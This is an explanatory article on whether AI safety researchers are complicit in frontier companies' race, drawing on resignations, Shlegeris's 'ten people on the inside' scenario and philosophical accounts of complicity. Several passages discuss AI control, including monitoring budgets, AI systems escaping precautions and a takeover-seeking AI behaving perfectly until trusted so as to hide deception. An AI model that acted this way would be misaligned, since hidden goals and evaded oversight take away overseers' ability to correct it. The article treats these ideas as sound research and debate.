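# Are safety researchers complicit when they work inside AI companies that are racing?

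## What does the objection say, and whom does it concern?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models. The leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each employs people to make AI less dangerous. Many of these people believe that the systems their employers are building could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Critics say that by working there they share responsibility for the danger. People in the field have argued about this since at least 2017, mostly among themselves, and newspapers began covering the argument in September 2026.

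That month Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many of the safety researchers he knew wanted to do right by the world but felt that their companies were trapped in a race. As he described their choice, if they stop, less conscientious people take their place, but if they continue, they "risk participating in enormous harm themselves".

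Both halves of this dilemma depend on a guess about what would happen without the researcher. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same job if a given person did not. Marginal influence is the difference that adding one person makes. A researcher who would not be replaced faces a different choice from one who would be replaced by someone less scrupulous. Defenders of staying often have modest gains in mind. Even a company in a hurry will tolerate some minimal safety measures, which lower the risk without making it small. They reason that if the potential harm is large enough, even a small reduction in risk is worth devoting a career to.

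### What makes it a race

Benton says that the companies aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, and hope to get there with systems that improve themselves. The race is the competition between these companies, and between countries, to build more capable AI first.

Executives describe their position much as Benton's colleagues do. They can slow down and fall behind, or press ahead and perhaps lose control, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Six weeks earlier, Axios had compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two competing companies would both be safer if both slowed. But a company that slows alone loses customers, investors and its leading position, and most of the danger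 remains because its rival keeps going. So each presses on whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had agreed to slow. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed a petition that accepted this analysis and asked Washington to back an international framework for pacing AI development. American companies and officials also fear that slowing alone would hand the lead to China.

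The race differs from a true prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in late 2025, writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that some competitors profess values that would lead them to keep racing even if everyone else agreed to stop. If he is right, a voluntary pact would not be enough, and someone would have to enforce it.

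Benton objects that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. He adds that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could face antitrust liability. In the dispute over complicity, critics treat the race as the wrong the companies are committing, while the companies' defenders cite it as the reason no company can stop alone.

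### The people concerned

Capabilities work, such as designing and running large training runs, is meant to make AI systems more able, while safety work is meant to make them less dangerous. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Benton to write, did capabilities work. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was a researcher in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from an enormous body of text. Coxon called his colleagues' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake.

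On the safety side, alignment researchers look for ways to make models act as their designers intend. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, and other staff write public safety reports explaining what the tests found and why the company thinks a release is acceptable. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) also includes the staff who draft rules for releasing systems safely and the security engineers who protect models from theft. This review, the standard advice on the question, comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want careers that do good. 80,000 Hours argues that jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk can be among the best available, but that the vast majority of jobs at these companies mainly help the company succeed and bring powerful AI closer.

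AI companies had few safety staff when two writers debated the question in *Debate: Is it ethical to work at AI capabilities companies?*, arguing sides assigned to them at random. One of them guessed, very roughly, that all the companies together employed 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers.

A pretraining researcher's job is to make AI more capable, but whether safety staff also contribute to this is disputed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward the kind of answers people rate highly, illustrates the dispute. 80,000 Hours notes that most people class this method as alignment work and that it has helped to control models, but also that it has arguably sped up the whole field. A former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher goes much further in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, a critical history of the field, and concludes that the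 distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

### Why the objection bites hardest on the worried

An engineer who thinks AI is no more dangerous than other new technologies can reject the critics' premise. That engineer may be mistaken, or even negligent, but is not acting against their own beliefs. A safety researcher who thinks the risk is unacceptable cannot give that answer, and several insiders have said publicly how high they think the risk is.

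Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety work, before joining Anthropic to help write the document that sets out the intended character of its model Claude. He gives a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future, and sees a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important part in that. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said publicly that more senior employees tend to be more worried. For comparison, Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome,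 and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

These figures are personal judgments, and no one has a method for checking them. A high number alone does not make a risk unacceptable. Patients accept a one-in-ten chance of dying in an operation when the disease is worse, but they choose that risk themselves. Carlsmith believes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living human, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence do not currently justify the risk. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He supports capability restraint, which means slowing or halting the development of more capable AI, especially by agreement or law.

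Carlsmith accepts nearly everything the critics say about the companies, but he still took the job. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He does not think it follows that Anthropic should shut down on its own in the world as it is, and he thinks it follows even less that nobody worried about AI should work there. One reader commented that the essay was a full justification for turning the job down, attached to the opposite conclusion. Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. They disagree about whether a person can condemn an enterprise as a whole and still be right to join it for a particular task.

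### Four claims in one word

Complicity is moral responsibility for taking part in or contributing to a wrong that others commit, called the principal wrong. In arguments about AI companies, people use the word to make at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Taken most literally, the objection is that safety researchers share responsibility for a wrong. This requires that someone is committing a wrong or will commit one. If racing is a regrettable but justified response to reckless rivals, the researchers have nothing to be complicit in. If racing is wrong, critics must still say when the wrong occurs. It may occur only if catastrophe comes. Or it may already be wrong to expose billions of people to the risk without their consent, even if everyone survives, in which case the companies are committing the wrong now. The researcher must also contribute to the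 wrong, or belong to the group that commits it, in a way that carries blame, and must know or be in a position to know what is going on. The researcher need not make the outcome any worse. 80,000 Hours, which mostly reasons about consequences, allows that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work oneself even when it would get done either way. Carlsmith likewise separates whether working at an AI company does good from whether it is permissible, though his intuition is that for some people there the answer to both is yes.

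A different charge is that safety work speeds up the race. This causal claim counts against the work only if it brings more capable AI sooner than if the person had stayed away, if sooner is worse, and if the harm from lost time exceeds whatever risk the same work removes. People contest each of these conditions. A successful alignment technique can draw in money and talent, because a model that does what users want sells better. But 80,000 Hours mentions the possibility that delay now would mean a faster and more dangerous leap later, because computing hardware would keep accumulating in the meantime. *What just happened?* describes hearing many arguments of that sort at OpenAI and, in retrospect, regards them as mostly rationalization. Replaceability also matters a great deal. If an equally good candidate would have done identical work, the person who took the job has sped up nothing, though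 they may still share responsibility.

Critics also say that safety researchers make their employers seem more trustworthy. An endorsement signal is what outsiders infer about a company from the fact that safety-minded people work there. The signal does harm only if outsiders notice who works where, conclude that the company is safer than it is, and act on that conclusion, for instance by regulating the company less or joining it. Carlsmith worries about giving an inaccurate impression, and published his reservations partly to correct for it. He also admits that his choice to work at Anthropic carries some endorsement, since he would be less comfortable working at some of its competitors.

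The last claim is that working at a company distorts researchers' judgment. Someone joins believing the company is reckless and, after some years of its salary, shares and social life, no longer believes so. This counts against the job only if the change comes from the surroundings rather than from better evidence, and if it affects what the person does, by keeping them silent or keeping them there past the point when they once meant to leave. Telling the two sources of change apart is hard, especially for the person concerned. Carlsmith expects some pull of this kind but won't commit in advance to learning nothing from his colleagues. The problem also affects people outside the companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, admits in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that for years he believed what he needed to believe in order to keep doing research he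 loved. Lost judgment does not in itself wrong anyone else. But if it is common, insiders' assurances on the other three points are less reliable, even when they are sincere.

In real jobs, one of the four claims can be true without another. An engineer unknown outside the company can speed up the race without lending anyone trust, while a well-known evaluator can lend a great deal of trust without making any model more capable. Critics often raise two further worries that do not concern complicity. They worry that the companies, Anthropic above all, absorb too much of the talent available for AI safety, and that people can pursue capability restraint better from outside. Either could be true of a researcher who has done nothing blameworthy but would be more useful elsewhere.

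### How joining a company became a career

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. The next year, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area, and researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which linked worries about future AI to faults that people could study in existing systems. Its co-lead author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. In July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, which had about 55 employees. Its safety team was Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third member due within weeks.

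Those details come from Robert Wiblin's interview for 80,000 Hours, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). Much of it was recruitment. It explained how to train for a job at OpenAI or DeepMind, either by taking a doctorate in machine learning or by testing yourself at home, rebuilding models from recent papers as fast as you can. The moral stakes looked different then. Amodei said AI could in principle destroy humanity, but he called this a tail risk and thought it perhaps more likely than not that the way to make AI safe would become clear as AI drew closer. Wiblin's summary described OpenAI and DeepMind as cooperating closely to avoid a race to deploy unsafe technology.

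More such advice followed in the 80,000 Hours episode *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018), where Leike discussed DeepMind's research and how to apply there. In another 80,000 Hours episode, Daniel Ziegler said he had dropped out of a doctorate at Stanford, prepared for about six weeks and got a job at OpenAI. He thought many others could do the same.

There was a little criticism from the start. Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to check its work, and that OpenAI took away this lead by becoming a credible competitor. He did not doubt that OpenAI's safety researchers were sincere, and he admired one of them, Christiano, a former housemate. But he could not see how sincere safety work and a push for more capable AI made sense in one organization. He was also troubled that Open Philanthropy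 had just given OpenAI its largest grant ever, in exchange for a board seat, and that the grant exceeded its recent gifts to four independent safety organizations combined.

*What just happened?* reports finding only a handful of other public discussions from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Its author reread one of them, a post critical of OpenAI, and found a downvote they had cast years earlier, probably out of fear that the safety community would alienate the company. That is one person's memory, but it suggests that the early silence did not always mean agreement.

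OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish from about 2022, as they began to sell products, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. By March 2023, the charge of "selling out" was familiar enough to be a party joke in the San Francisco Bay Area. Eevee overheard the joke and, in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023), asked members of the effective altruism movement, from which many safety researchers come, not to criticize people who did safety work at large companies.

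80,000 Hours published its review of such jobs that June, with the verdict "it's complicated". Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours announced a revised version in August 2024, saying that the events of the past year had made the organization more concerned. In that time, several safety-minded employees had resigned from OpenAI, and the public had learned that the company used financial pressure to make departing staff sign promises not to criticize it. In June 2025, Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long pessimistic about AI, gave a plainer answer in *Several promising software engineers have asked me: Should I work at a frontier AI lab?* He wrote that one more researcher would not substantially improve the odds, and that the companies' work was irresponsible on balance.

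The dispute had mostly taken place on internet forums, between people who knew each other, until Coxon resigned in September 2026. Public attention to AI risk then surged, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recorded in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (2026). A month after the resignation, Bengio wrote an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, asking the ones who put safety first to leave.

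## What could a few safety-minded people inside a careless company achieve?

People who defend staying at a company they distrust usually argue in general terms that having some careful people there is better than having none. In *Ten people on the inside*, a post from January 2025, Buck Shlegeris tried to describe what those people would do day to day. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI could do, and he credits many of the post's ideas to conversations with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. The post is about planning research and doesn't discuss morality, but it bears on complicity because an insider who cannot reduce the risk has no good effects to weigh against the critics' charges.

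### The scenario

Shlegeris sorts the situations an AI company could be in by how much caution it can manage. In the most cautious, the company makes a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough to use. His standard is a chance below 1 percent that the company's AI systems escape in their first year of use, and below 5 percent even if the systems try hard to defeat its precautions. He thinks competition will probably keep companies from meeting this standard. He expects riskier situations, in which even a fairly reasonable company is too rushed to take care over its precautions. A worse case is a rushed company that is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. He also allows for a war of survival, in which the developer considers an AI takeover no worse than defeat by its enemy and so has reason to risk a takeover.

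The ten people work at the rushed and unwilling company. Its leaders pay lip service to the dangers of AI in general, but they do not take misalignment seriously, which is the danger that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. They may be least concerned that a system could hide such goals until it can act on them. The ten are very concerned about both dangers. Like many startups, the company lets people work on what they choose to take on, so the ten have some freedom to build safety measures. But they have little political capital, and the company will keep them only as long as that is easier than firing them.

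Safety-minded people inside a careless company have the same aims as a responsible company would. They can gather concrete evidence of risk, in the hope of making others more willing to act. They can introduce measures that make an AI system less likely to escape or cause some other disaster. They can also do alignment research, working toward a model that people could defer to with as few worries as possible.

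Shlegeris has thought most about the safety measures. In this company, they must use little computing power, because the ten control only a small part of what the company has. They must also require almost nothing of anyone else, because the company will undo any measure that makes a colleague's work harder. The ten can run something as complicated as they like within their own team, but anything that affects another team's work has to be very simple. Shlegeris therefore favours research on precautions that a single team can operate by itself.

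Gathering evidence is the aim most likely to bring the ten into conflict with their employer, even though it seems to take few resources. One commenter on the post warned that a very irresponsible company might forbid them to publish, or stop the research before it found anything. The commenter added that the company might also dismiss research done elsewhere, and could not say which problem was worse. There may also be little to find. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, told Wiblin in July 2025 that an AI system trying to take over might do best to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Researchers might then see hints of deception inside the model, but they would have no bad behaviour to show a sceptical chief executive.

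Shlegeris calls it "scarily plausible" that the world ends up relying on a group like this. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) later ranked plans by the political will they need. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation to win about ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for that work. Plan D is for the ten people's situation, where a small team inside the company has a little compute and hardly any support.

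### How much computing power would they get?

Researchers use computing power (compute) for nearly every experiment on a large model and every automated check on its behaviour. In the comments, people argued about how much compute the ten could expect. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, an equal share would give the ten 1 percent. Shlegeris imagined 3 percent. Greenblatt had argued for raising the number because some of what the ten want would be obviously reasonable and they could justify it for reasons besides safety. His examples included monitoring how people inside the company use its AI and training a model to give forecasts and advice.

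Rohin Shah, a research scientist on the technical safety team at DeepMind, also started from 1 percent but lowered it to 0.3 percent. He argued that the ten wouldn't be the sort of team that uses much compute, and that the company should expect less benefit from their work than from other research, since otherwise its other researchers would already be doing it. Another commenter suggested estimating a company's spending on compute, taking 3 percent of that, and asking whether a careless company in a hurry would give that much to a subject it didn't care about. The commenter thought this was probably more than the compute that OpenAI had promised its own safety team and then withheld.

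Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute and uses a fifth of it to run AI systems for its own staff, and that checking a piece of that internal work costs a tenth as much as producing it. Checking all of it would then cost $200 million a year, or 2 percent of the compute budget. These figures are invented, but they show how much the cost of checking depends on the share of compute used internally.

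| Share of compute | Where the figure comes from | Yearly value | Internal AI work the team could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Shlegeris and Greenblatt | $300 million | All of it, with a third of the budget left for research |
| 1% | Equal share for ten of 1,000 researchers | $100 million | Half, with nothing left over |
| 0.3% | Shah | $30 million | About one seventh, with nothing left over |

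With 3 percent, the ten could monitor everything and still run experiments. With 1 percent, they would have to choose between monitoring and research, or do some of each badly. With 0.3 percent, they could only monitor a sample, and they would need to know which parts of the company were doing the riskiest work. A small budget hurts research less than it hurts monitoring, because a team can pick smaller experiments. Shah thought 0.3 percent was enough for useful safety work, so he did not treat the number as central to his disagreement with Shlegeris.

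Greenblatt's reason for the higher figure also has a drawback. The ten get more than an equal share only by choosing projects that the company can justify on other grounds, and the company might eventually have done some of those projects without them. Precautions that only the ten care about would have to be taken with whatever remained.

### Colleagues, secrecy and hiring

Shah mainly objected that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. He thought Shlegeris greatly underestimated how complicated a large company's systems are and how many constraints, including legal ones, the people who run them must respect. The commenter who had questioned the 3 percent agreed, saying that people in a fast-moving company treat a system as finished once it barely works and move on, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that offsets the risk of breaking it.

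Shlegeris asked which laws Shah had in mind, since he was mostly picturing measures for AI used only inside the company. He also thought Shah was generalizing from Google, DeepMind's parent, whose systems are more complicated than most. Shah then allowed one exception, saying the team could review what AI systems had done inside the company after the fact, without holding up anyone's work. This would still make some jobs harder, but he thought the team could overcome that, especially if the reviews also gave the company information it wanted. Another commenter similarly suggested favouring safety measures that improve the product, for instance by catching users' attempts to get around its restrictions.

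So the two sides agree on at least one thing the ten could probably do. Its weakness is that a review after the fact comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. It protects best against an AI system that misbehaves in small ways before doing anything drastic, and least against one that waits, as in Karnofsky's example.

A different commenter listed ways the company could defeat the ten without firing them. It might keep information within separate teams, so that the ten could not inspect risky work themselves and would have to find someone in each team to do it. Shah replied that no one needs to plan this. Information flows very badly by default in any fast-moving organization of more than 1,000 people, he said, and still flows badly after the company works to improve it. He guessed that most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would agree, though he admitted that he might again be relying too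 much on his experience at Google. His reply makes the difficulty worse for Shlegeris, because if the ten must pester colleagues to learn what is going on, even watching burdens other people.

The company might also conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. The ten can protect themselves from dismissal by being easy to tolerate, but the company doesn't have to replace those who leave. If two leave each year and nobody replaces them, the group will be gone in five years. The company also has more reason to let the group shrink as it produces more evidence of danger.

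The most serious possibility on the list is that AI will take over so much of the work that a handful of trusted people can build superintelligence in secret. Leaders might want this because they fear leaks or because they mean to seize power. The ten could then keep their budget, their freedom and their monitoring system while the dangerous project went on out of their sight. Their best hope would be that the leaders let one of them into the inner group, but leaders who fear leaks have little reason to choose someone known to worry about safety. This would happen once AI can do most research, which is also when the ten could contribute most.

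All of this assumes ten capable people. Shah thought that ten very well-chosen people might achieve something, but that ten safety researchers picked at random probably would not, and he saw no reason to assume they would be well chosen. Shlegeris largely conceded the point, writing that at least some of the ten would need a drive and a political skill that are unusual, though not unknown, among safety researchers. He had claimed from the start only that the ten could substantially reduce the risk if they were really thoughtful about it. A researcher who relies on the argument therefore has to ask whether they can win over an impatient manager, as well as whether they understand AI.

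Another commenter argued that the people who had already quit knew their companies from within and knew what safety staff were supposed to achieve there, so their leaving suggests that it could not be done. The commenter added that some might have cited safety to cover a poor performance review. In Shlegeris's experience, most of those who left over their company's lack of caution found working there very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. If so, their leaving is weak evidence about what someone willing to put up with the unpleasantness could achieve.

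### Help from outside

The ten people inside a careless company don't have to invent every safety measure they install. Shlegeris expects that when the danger is greatest, far more people who worry about catastrophe will be outside the company than inside it. He wants the people outside to do "exportable" research, meaning research that the ten can use.

The most useful safety work depends on which company is ahead. If one careless company has a clear lead, more responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader can adopt over reducing the risks from their own systems. If several companies are level and only some are careless, the safety-minded people at a careless company should focus on keeping it from causing a catastrophe. They can leave research of general use to people at the careful companies, who have equally good models to study. But as one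 commenter noted, it is hard to be sure that a rival is far ahead when companies keep some of their progress private.

Contracts are another obstacle. Joe Rogero warned in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* that an employee who makes an important discovery about alignment may be under a strict agreement not to share it outside the company. This is a problem for anyone who joins a company to produce safety research for the whole field, unless the company has decided to publish. It matters less to the plan for the ten, who mostly need to bring in other people's published work.

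### Where the case is strongest

Shlegeris claims that having ten safety-minded people inside a company is much better than having none, though he does not claim that 110 is much better than 100. He writes that it would be good if every major AI developer had at least some staff working hard and intelligently on misalignment with a minimal budget. The first few people do the obvious things that take few resources but that nobody else there would do. Once those are in place, a newcomer either helps with them or moves on to measures that take more resources and bother colleagues more, which are the ones a careless company refuses.

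A reader asked whether this meant that fewer safety staff should resign in protest. Shlegeris answered that he usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic, because many people there will try to use reasonable safety techniques, so one more adds much less. He wrote that working there might still make sense, especially for someone who thinks it's a good place to do research that others can use.

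The exception matters because several of the best-known people in the dispute over complicity, including Benton, Coxon, Carlsmith and Hubinger, have worked at Anthropic. None of them can rely on the argument about the ten as it stands. It applies best to the companies that safety researchers least want to join, which are also the ones whose conduct gives critics the most to object to.

Safety researchers are scarce. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. If a large share of them work at one relatively careful company, some of its competitors may have little more than the ten people Shlegeris describes, and moving a few researchers to those competitors could do more good than recruiting new ones to the careful company. Those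 who moved would leave congenial colleagues for a workplace where they had to take care every day not to antagonize people.

### A careful company that others copy

People who defend working at Anthropic need a different argument, and Karnofsky gave Wiblin one. He pointed out that he is not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder and so has a large financial stake in the company. He added that this made the job easier for him to justify, because outsiders would not have seen him as independent at a nonprofit either. He does not think that everyone who cares about AI safety should work at Anthropic.

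Karnofsky is as pessimistic as most critics. Asked how well humanity is handling the arrival of advanced AI, he gave it close to zero out of ten. But he thinks some ways of reducing the risk are open only to a company that competes at the frontier. Such a company can develop precautions cheap enough for its rivals to adopt, and its example puts pressure on them to do so. It can also gain a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit. Rivals then have to become more responsible to attract the same people, and may develop precautions of their own. Finally, the company can report publicly how the most capable models behave in tests and in ordinary use.

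The precautions discussed in the interview include Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a system that tracks how people use a model while protecting their privacy. The plan only works if such precautions barely slow the company down, because rivals have no reason to copy a company that falls behind.

He compares this with Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. The foundation funded advocates who asked grocers and fast food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. A few protesters were often enough to persuade a company, and he thinks companies have kept perhaps half of the pledges, maybe more. He regards this as the foundation's most successful programme, and he says it worked only because the change was cheap for the companies and still helped the animals. The goal was to improve the animals' situation, without expecting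 to make it good. He accepts the same limit for AI, since he sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

The comparison is imperfect because a disaster at one careless AI company could harm everyone, even if half of all AI companies adopt good precautions, whereas roughly half the hens benefit if half of all companies keep their pledges. Karnofsky argues that partial success counts for more than this suggests, because responsible companies' AI systems could detect and resist a rogue system from a careless one. He also thinks that fairly simple measures might be enough to get useful work out of roughly human-level AI. A few months of that work could equal millions of years of one person's labour, some of it spent making later systems safe, so on his view these measures only have to hold for a short time. His personal guess is that things have about a 50% chance of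 going well even if humanity stays reckless, but the plan depends heavily on early systems being less power-seeking than he fears they could be.

Karnofsky knows that many people think his job is inherently unethical. He takes them to be reasoning as they would about littering, where each person should do what would be best if everyone of like mind did it. He accepts this rule but denies that it condemns him. If everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow slightly, which he would welcome in itself. But the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent and be glad to have fewer competitors, and he thinks the overall result would be worse. In his view, many of the people running other companies do not believe in the danger or do not mind it, so those companies are not trapped in a race they want to slow. AI company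 employees later signed a petition that describes the race as such a trap. But employees do not set a company's pace, and his argument requires only a few well-funded competitors that would race whatever others did.

One of Shlegeris's ten can hope that their employer loses the race, but Karnofsky thinks Anthropic should care a great deal about winning, because its influence depends on having some of the best models. The charge of speeding up the race therefore applies more directly to his plan. In his summary of the interview, Wiblin mentions outside critics who worry that Anthropic's efforts to stay at the frontier encourage racing, and that this cancels out much or all of the good its research does. In an earlier essay, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Karnofsky had called support for successful but careful AI projects highly controversial, and noted that many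 of his readers assumed it did more harm than good. His case also depends on Anthropic staying both competitive and careful. A few years earlier he had not been sure that any company could do this, and he told Wiblin that it might not last.

The two plans also depend on each other. Precautions developed at a careful company do nothing at a careless one until somebody there installs them, and ten people with a tiny budget need precautions that someone else has already made cheap. Both plans may also need outside pressure. The egg companies gave way because protesters were embarrassing them, and *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) argues that the AI safety field has neglected this kind of pressure. Douglas writes that ideally some people would build trust with the companies while others confronted them in public, but that money and status draw people toward the companies. He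 points out that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has never directly funded campaigns for a pause, and that junior researchers hold back from criticizing the companies. He also describes the shared workplace that has long housed Redwood as firmly on the side of working with insiders.

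## What makes a person complicit in a wrong that others commit?

Careful people inside a reckless company could lower the risk and still share responsibility for what the company does. Whether they do depends on what complicity requires, which philosophers dispute. Some look at whether a person joined in, others at whether the person's work helped bring about the wrong. Safety researchers joined their companies on purpose, but they often cannot tell whether their work makes a catastrophe more or less likely, so they may be complicit on the first view but not the second.

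### Joining in and helping

People commonly assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and had some control over whether it happened. Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that the members of a group may do something terrible together while each can truthfully say that it would have happened anyway. Kutz (2000) points out in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, that nobody would then be accountable, since a group consists only of its members.

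One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had been absent. He nevertheless holds each of them accountable for the firestorm. Under his Complicity Principle, people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, however little difference they make individually. They need not want the harm, so the principle also covers an airman who hated the mission but intentionally flew his part of it.

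In the next chapter, *Complicitous Accountability*, he treats this intention as a threshold. Everyone who meant to take part has crossed it, but how they should answer for the wrong depends on their position and their relation to the victims. He also discusses people who consider their own task in isolation and refuse to see what everyone's tasks produce together. A researcher who thinks only about the next experiment could be one of them.

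John Gardner, a legal philosopher at Oxford, denied that anyone can be complicit in a wrong without causally contributing to it. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007) starts from Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a courageous man refuses to take part in the lie, even if it goes on to dominate the world. This puzzles Gardner, who does not see how a wrong can come into the world through someone who has no effect on it. He concludes that principals and accomplices both make a difference, but that accomplices make theirs through what the principal does. For example, a man who hires a killer causes the death through the killing that the hired man commits.

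For Gardner, trying to help with a wrong makes someone complicit only if the help contributes to it. Suppose a friend lends a burglar a crowbar, and the burglar uses it, although he could have got in another way. Gardner and Kutz both count the friend as an accomplice. They disagree about a case where the crowbar stays in the burglar's bag as a spare. Gardner holds that the friend then tried to help and failed, unless having a spare made the burglar bolder. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that potential causation is enough, because the burglar might have needed the spare.

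A person can also contribute causally to a wrong without making a difference to it. Katz argues that shoppers do this when they buy from companies that do wrong. So many people buy the product that one purchase changes nothing, but each purchase is still one of the causes of what the company does. The same could be true of one engineer among thousands.

Gardner uses the example of an arms dealer to explain why "someone else would do it" is a poor defence. The dealer must justify his own sales, even though competitors would take over his customers if he retired, leaving just as many weapons in the world. He could cite their sales in his defence only if he sold arms to prevent worse sales by others, which arms dealers generally do not do. A safety researcher might take a job for that kind of reason, as might Bernard Williams's chemist, who is offered a weapons job that a more zealous man would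 otherwise take. Gardner's argument therefore leaves the defence open to someone who acted for that reason, but not to someone who only thinks of it afterwards.

### Degrees of blame

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin draw on emergency medical work in war zones to discuss helping people who do wrong. They try to say whether a contributor deserves blame and, if so, how much.

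Lepora and Goodin think Kutz confuses joining a project with contributing to it. A householder who gives money to a Scout troop contributes to its project without becoming a Scout. They also imagine a wife who drugs her husband so that she can see her lover, and a doctor who knows her plan and prescribes the drugs for a large fee. The doctor doesn't share her aim and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. He is still complicit, because he knows that he is contributing to what she does and that it is wrong. He would also be complicit if he didn't know but could and should have known.

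A co-principal does something worse than contribute to a wrong, because their act is part of the wrong itself. Lepora and Goodin write in their précis of the book (2017) that every co-principal bears full responsibility for the result. At the other extreme, someone whose act could not possibly have affected the wrong is not complicit in it, though the act may be objectionable for other reasons.

For people between these extremes, blame depends on four factors:

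- **Badness** is how bad the principal wrong is. The character of the person who commits it does not count here.
- **Responsibility** depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, and whether they knew, or could and should have known, that they were contributing and that the act was wrong.
- **Contribution** is how much the contributor's act did, or might do, toward the wrong.
- **Shared purpose** is how far the contributor wants what the wrongdoer wants.

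Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula in algebraic form. Written out in words, it is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Someone with zero responsibility deserves no blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't to blame. Someone who doesn't share the wrongdoers' purpose can still deserve a great deal of blame, as the doctor does. The formula makes sense only for acts that contribute to the wrong, since otherwise a person who only approved of a crime would be complicit in it.

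A slight contribution to an enormous wrong can be worse than a large contribution to a small one, because the formula multiplies contribution by badness. To use invented numbers, a fully responsible researcher who makes a contribution of 0.01 to a wrong with a badness of 1,000 scores 10. A fully responsible person who makes a full contribution of 1 to a wrong with a badness of 5 scores only 5. If the wrong is endangering everyone alive, critics don't have to show that any one researcher contributes much. Nobody has a scale for measuring badness, though, so the formula is more useful for identifying which considerations matter than for computing an answer.

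The most precise part of the contribution factor is centrality, Lepora and Goodin's term for the share of the ways a wrong might come about, weighted by probability, in which the contributor's act is necessary. For example, a company that is going to release a dangerous model might have a 70 percent chance of doing so because an evaluator approves it and a 30 percent chance of doing so because the chief executive overrules the evaluator. The approval then has a centrality of 0.7. An engineer whom the company could replace in 19 out of 20 equally likely scenarios has a centrality of 0.05. On this view, being replaceable reduces a contributor's blame but does not remove it.

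A contribution also counts for more if nobody can undo it, if few further choices separate it from the wrong, or if the contributor helped make the plan. A scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job to somebody else's specification are both complicit, but they play very different parts.

Lepora and Goodin judge whether a person contributed to a wrong by what that person could expect when acting. A backup assassin who never fires has still contributed, because the other assassin's gun might have jammed. They therefore agree with Kutz about the spare crowbar, but they require only knowledge, while he requires an intention to take part. Under their rule, a good outcome would not clear a researcher who had knowingly helped an AI company take an unacceptable risk.

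### Formal and material cooperation

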